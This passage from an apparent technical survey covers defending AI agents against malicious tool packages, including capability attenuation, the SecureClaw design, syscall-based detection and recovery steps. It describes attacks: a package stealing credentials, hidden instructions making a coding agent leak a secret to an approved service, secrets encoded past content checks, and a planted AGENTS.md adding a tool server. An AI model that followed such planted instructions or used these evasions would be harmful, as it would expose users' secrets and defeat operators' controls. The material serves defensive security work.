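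Two days is a reasonable wait for a new feature, but it may be too long if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the old version. The upgrade experiments give little guidance on this choice because they tested improvements to robot skills, not security fixes. A strict process that rejects more than half of good upgrades could also reject a needed fix. Behavioural comparisons are especially likely to raise a false alarm, because a fix is supposed to change what the package does.

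The operator can often reduce the danger before installing anything, for example by denying the tool that contains the flaw. This only narrows the policy, so it doesn't need a staged release, although users lose the tool for a while. The fix can then go through the automated comparison and the sandbox on the same day. If it passes both and requires no new permissions, the operator can skip the shadow stage and monitor the package more closely after activation.

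The choice is harder when a fix comes with new features. Suppose version 3 of the document reader also repairs a flaw that lets a malicious document run code. If the package still works without network access, the company can install version 3 at once for the fix, have the runtime block that access, and test the lookup feature at the normal pace. If it doesn't, the company can ask the author to add the fix to version 2 and, until the fix arrives, use the package only on trusted documents.

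## Limiting the damage and recovering

Some bad packages will pass every check and run as a trusted part of the agent. The harm they do depends on which files, keys and network addresses they can reach, and on how quickly the operator can remove the packages.

### One credential thief and four limits

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP package that does what its user asked but also reads a credentials file, copies it to a hidden temporary file and posts it to an attacker's server. Suppose a company has installed such a package to search its support tickets. The package needs only the key for the ticket service. But the runtime normally starts programs with the developer's own privileges, so the package can also open the files where the developer keeps cloud passwords and access tokens.

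Process isolation keeps the package from reaching those files. The operator runs the package in a container that holds only its own program and the folder it works on. The container has to isolate the package itself, because an agent's built-in sandbox may not cover it. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, apparently doesn't cover MCP servers.

The package still has the ticket key, because it can't work without one. The operator can limit the damage from a stolen key by restricting it to reading one project's tickets and making it expire after an hour. A thief could still take the key, but couldn't use it to delete tickets or get into the company's cloud account.

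A network limit that lets the container connect only to the ticket service stops the package from posting anything to the attacker's server. The package might then try to add that server to the policy's list of permitted addresses. That attempt will fail if the policy is stored where neither the package nor the agent can write, such as an administrator's managed settings, and if no answer to an approval prompt can change it.

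| What the package tries | What stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the developer's cloud keys | Isolation | Someone left a key in the project folder |
| Changing or deleting tickets | A narrow credential | The package can read tickets until the key expires |
| Posting stolen data to the attacker | A network limit | The package hides the data in a request to the ticket service |
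| Permitting the attacker's address | A policy outside its reach | Another program with more privileges changes the policy for it |

Isolation helps most in this example because it acts before the package has anything valuable to steal. It helps less with a package that deploys software to the cloud. Such a package needs a powerful key, so the operator has to rely more on the other three limits.

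### Authority that can only shrink

A package may pass part of its work to another program or agent, which raises the question of what the helper may do. Capability attenuation is the rule that whatever a component delegates must be a subset of what it holds. If *K*ᵢ is the set of capabilities that the *i*th component in a chain holds, then at every step

*K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, builds a whole system around this rule. One component, the reasoning plane, decides about every action. The other four planes are the company's existing controls on networks, identities, machines and data, and they carry out the decision. The reasoning plane works out what the last component in a chain may do from the intersection of all the sets, leaving out any capability that has expired:

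*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

A developer who can read and change tickets might give an agent permission only to read them. The agent can pass that permission on to the ticket package, but it can't let the package change tickets or keep the permission longer than the agent does. Each delegator signs its own step of the delegation, so a package would have to forge a signature to widen its permissions.

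Tallam claims that no action can run under this architecture unless *K*\* contains the capability it needs. Tallam assumes that the reasoning plane is uncompromised, that nobody has stolen a signing key, and that no action bypasses the architecture, and argues from the structure of the design, without a formal proof. In tests on 5,000 random chains, a program calculated *K*\* correctly every time and rejected all 5,000 attempts to add a capability. However, the calculation is fairly simple, and the tests only modelled the agent and the four enforcement planes in software. They don't show whether a company's real controls would enforce the result.

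*AgentKernel* applies the same idea to policies from different sources. An agent may do only what its developer declared, its operator granted and the current context allows:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

A sub-agent must receive strictly fewer capabilities than its parent, and its identity can't outlast the parent's. The system keeps the agent's private key in a separate trusted program, so a package that takes over the agent can't copy the key. Before a tool starts, the system restricts which operating-system functions the tool and its child processes can use.

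These guarantees hold only if the agent has no other way to reach its models, tools or storage. One forgotten password in an environment variable could break that assumption. The paper lists an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems as its main contributions, but no experiment, so AgentKernel is best treated as a proposal.

Attenuation also can't prevent harm from a combination of permitted actions. An agent that may read confidential tickets and may send email can leak the tickets without exceeding its capabilities. Tallam therefore adds rules that depend on what the agent has already done, such as a ban on outside messages after it has read confidential data.

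*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this kind of memory matters, using 12 attacks of five steps each. An idealised policy that judged each action separately missed four of them. The paper's own system, which combines shrinking capabilities with labels that follow data from step to step, stopped all 12 and let all 12 harmless workflows through. A cruder version of the labels rejected 83% of the harmless workflows.

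On a larger set of mostly single actions, the researchers' system blocked 93.9% of attacks before they used the results to correct it, and it blocked no harmless actions. A small language model that judged the same actions blocked every attack, but also 98.3% of the harmless actions. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, and 12 attacks are too few to give a reliable rate.

### When the runtime itself is compromised

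*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls the entire runtime. It moves sensitive reads out of the runtime to a trusted gateway, and moves every action that affects the outside world to a separate trusted executor.

In their example, an agent has to send an invoice to an approver. The gateway puts the invoice in a protected data store and gives the runtime a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor and the amount. The runtime then proposes sending the invoice. The gateway writes out the complete request, including the recipient and the caller's identity, and a policy engine approves exactly that request. The executor computes a fingerprint of the request with a secret key and compares it with the one in the approval. It also checks that the approval is recent and unused. It fetches and sends the invoice only if every check passes. If the runtime changes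 the recipient after the approval, the fingerprints differ and the executor refuses the request.

This design aims to ensure that every outside action matches an approved request and that protected data reaches the runtime only as deliberate summaries. Ma and Schmid also analyse what happens when an attacker controls one of the other components.

| Compromised component | Control over outside actions | Secrecy of protected data |
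|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Survives | Survives, except for what summaries and permitted actions release |
| Gateway | Weakened, because the gateway can misrepresent a request | Fails |
| Data store | May send the wrong data if the attacker can alter its records | Fails |
| Policy engine | Fails if the engine approves forbidden requests | Fails for the information the engine receives |
| Executor | Fails completely | May fail for the data the executor fetches |

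The design moves trust from a large program that reads untrusted text to a few smaller ones that don't rely on a language model's judgment. Operators still have to protect those smaller programs, especially the executor.

Ma and Schmid prove a bound on the chance that a compromised runtime gets an unapproved action past the executor. In words,

*P*(unapproved action) ≤ *P*(forged approval) + *P*(two different requests share a fingerprint)

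Both probabilities on the right are negligible with standard cryptography. But the proof assumes that every outside action passes through the executor, that the written request includes every detail that affects the result, and that the executor remembers used approvals even after a crash.

A second proof, on secrecy, shows that an attacker who makes *q* guesses at *N* valid reference numbers, each *κ* bits long, has a chance of a hit of at most *qN*/2^*κ*, plus a small term for how the system generates the numbers. With 128 bits, a billion guesses at a million numbers would have about a 3 in 10²⁴ chance of succeeding.

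That proof covers a version of the system without summaries, but the tested system used them. Ma and Schmid compared the summaries of 122 pairs of documents, each pair differing in one secret. The summaries differed in 35 pairs, including every pair where the secret was in the first 512 characters of a message's text. A password near the top of an email could therefore reach the runtime.

The researchers also tested the system on three benchmarks, mostly with GPT-4o mini. Agent Security Bench tests whether an attacker's instructions lead to harmful actions, and AgentLeak tests for leaks in final answers, shared memory and messages between agents.

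| Benchmark | Successful attacks or leaks without a defence | With SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 31.5% | 0.6% (4 of 629) |
| Agent Security Bench | 91.7% | 0% (0 of 2,000) |
| AgentLeak | 94.0% | 3.2% (16 of 496) |

All four successful attacks on AgentDojo used actions that the policy allowed, but with the wrong recipient, for example. The protection also reduced the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%.

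These benchmarks test deceived models more than hostile runtimes. To test hostile runtimes, Ma and Schmid ran 25 direct attacks on the approval process, such as altering recipients and reusing approvals. The executor rejected all 25 and accepted four legitimate requests. In a smaller experiment, they switched off the reference numbers but kept the executor. Secrets then appeared in messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacks, which supports using both controls.

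SecureClaw also depends on correctly identifying which data to protect. In tests that made it miss 1% of the protected fields, secrets leaked in 18 of 496 attacks. When it missed 20%, secrets leaked in 85. If the ticket package can open the credentials file directly, it can bypass the gateway, so SecureClaw doesn't replace process isolation.

### A permitted destination can still receive a secret

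SecureClaw's approval covers a request's content as well as its destination. *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a case study from November 2026, measures what can happen when a system checks only the destination. In its central example, a coding agent has to upload a status report to an approved service, and hidden instructions tell it to include a secret.

The researchers compared five setups: no control, a guard that checks the model's proposed calls, a sandbox, both together, and both with an extra check on content. When they combined the guard and the sandbox, a program outside the sandbox delivered the requests that the guard had approved. They did 110 runs on a first set of 11 tasks and 300 on a second set of 30. They judged each run by the data that reached two test servers and by changes to protected files, not by the controls' own logs, because a log can record a blocked request even if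 the data got out another way.

With the sandbox alone, no attack did observed harm. But the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second, because the sandbox also blocked legitimate uploads. Adding the outside program restored the uploads but also delivered secrets, because the destination was on the approved list and nothing examined the request's contents.

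The extra check refused any upload that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. All the harmless tasks then succeeded, but two attacks in the second set got through by sending only the secret value from a line. Other experiments showed that encoding a secret could also hide it. The researchers' own detector missed three leaks, so a count of zero does not prove that nothing leaked.

A stricter rule worked better in a very small test. It allowed only one exact report and blocked both attack runs, but it also blocked two harmless reports with different formatting. Once the comparison ignored those differences, both harmless reports went through and both attacks still failed. A rule like this suits a report with a fixed form, but it would be much harder to write one for ordinary emails.

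The researchers repeated the main comparison with two existing tools, SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox, in 80 runs. They could score only 68 because the model serving as judge failed in the other 12. In the scored runs, the sandbox stopped the attacks that the guard had missed, but encoded secrets again got out through the outside program used for delivery.

The study used only small sets of tasks that the researchers had written and already explored, and the main experiments used one local model. The attacks came from text that the agent read, not from a malicious package. The results show that this combination can fail, but not how often it fails in real deployments. For the ticket package, they mean that limiting network access to the ticket service isn't enough if an attacker can read the data sent there.

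### System calls as evidence

After a leak, the operator has to find out what happened. The agent's transcript may show only an ordinary ticket search, but the operating system's records can show that the package also opened a credentials file and connected to another address.

King and colleagues tested how well such records reveal attacks. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, each in a new container. The sessions covered 17 kinds of threat, plus harmless work for comparison. Some used altered copies of 31 real MCP servers, while others used poisoned files, web pages or saved memories. The recorder logged system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, and captured about 3,500 events per session.

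The researchers then trained or prompted ten detectors on the system calls alone, the agent's text alone (its prompts, tool descriptions and transcript), and both together. The system calls were useful by themselves, but detectors generally worked better with both kinds of evidence than with either alone. Each kind revealed some attacks well that the other revealed poorly.

Typical malicious and harmless sessions looked much alike, even in the system-call measurements that best separated the two groups. This is understandable, since harmless coding also opens many files and starts many programs. The groups differed mainly in the most extreme tenth of the values.

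The detectors also examined only finished sessions, so they could help an investigation but couldn't stop the ticket package from sending a key. King and colleagues assumed the attacker hadn't interfered with the recorder. They didn't cover agents that run outside containers on shared machines or inside code editors, which leaves out many developers.

The detectors are worse at finding a malicious package that hasn't acted yet. The study counted a session as malicious only if the attack had a visible effect. It also tried counting sessions in which the poisoned material had loaded but the agent never used it, and the detectors' scores fell by 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A clean record is therefore no reason to keep a package that the operator knows is malicious.

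Records help only if the attacker can't delete them undetected. In Tallam's tests, a log in which each entry contained the hash of the previous one revealed 88.2% of deletions. It missed those at the end of the log, where no later entry referred to the missing one. Regularly saving a signed copy of the latest hash revealed all 2,000 deletions. The copy should be kept on another machine, or a package that controls the first machine could replace it.

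### Recovering in order

None of these studies tested a full recovery, so the order of steps below is based mainly on how packages, credentials and policies work. The operator should stop the affected agents first and keep them off the network until the last step is complete.

The operator first blocks the package centrally to stop it spreading, by adding it to the organisation's deny list and removing it from any internal marketplace. The operator should also block the files' hashes, the publisher and the servers the package contacts, because an attacker can publish the same files under another name. A machine that is switched off won't receive the new policy until it reconnects, so it should fetch the current policy before it loads any package.

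Removing a package from a public registry prevents new downloads from that registry, but it does not delete installed copies. Copies of the Paperclip skills, for example, stayed on users' machines after skills.sh removed them. The runtime usually loads installed files without checking whether the registry still lists the package. To block an installed copy, the runtime would have to check a list of withdrawn packages each time it loads a package.

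Permissions that the package has passed on may also outlast the block. In Tallam's design, a delegation records what the delegator held at the time, so the helper keeps the capability until it expires, even if the delegator loses it sooner. This is a good reason for short expiry times. *AgentKernel* proposes a faster method, in which revoking a parent agent's identity immediately cancels the identities of all its sub-agents.

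Next, the operator should save the package and the logs for the investigation, then remove the installed copies. Searching for the files' hashes finds renamed copies but misses altered ones. Copies may also be in project repositories, container images and backups. Any lock file or pin that names the bad version also has to change, or the next build will reinstall it. If the package ran code outside a container, rebuilding the machine from a clean image is safer than uninstalling the package, because an uninstaller removes only the files on its list.

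Deleting the package doesn't revoke stolen keys, which can stay valid long after the theft, as they did in the Nx attack. The operator has to replace every credential the package could have read, except those that reliable records show it never opened. The operator should revoke the old keys as soon as it discovers the theft, even before taking the other steps. It should create the new keys on a clean machine and keep them off the affected one until the recovery is finished, because anything the package left behind could steal them too. The operator also has to check whether the thief used the old keys to create new accounts or tokens, since replacing the keys won't remove those.

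The operator can then restore the last approved policy, with the new block added, and issue it under a higher version number. Comparing the policy files will reveal missing deny rules and new allow rules, but the operator also needs to check the startup options, approval mode and sandbox. The operator can test the restored policy by asking the agent to do something harmless that the policy forbids. Returning the agent to a saved checkpoint isn't safe, since the checkpoint may contain the compromised package or old permissions.

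Finally, the operator looks for settings that the package left behind, including hooks, tool servers, altered instruction files and programs set to start automatically. Settings for the whole user account matter as much as those in the project. For example, a planted AGENTS.md file added a tool server to Codex's account-wide settings. Some runtimes record who wrote a rule and can remove it along with the package. With others, the operator needs to compare the settings against a clean copy saved before the attack.

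Some effects of an attack can't be reversed. An attacker who has read a confidential ticket still knows what it said, and, as Tallam points out, nobody can unsend an email. Tallam's design therefore requires explicit permission in the policy before an agent takes an irreversible action.
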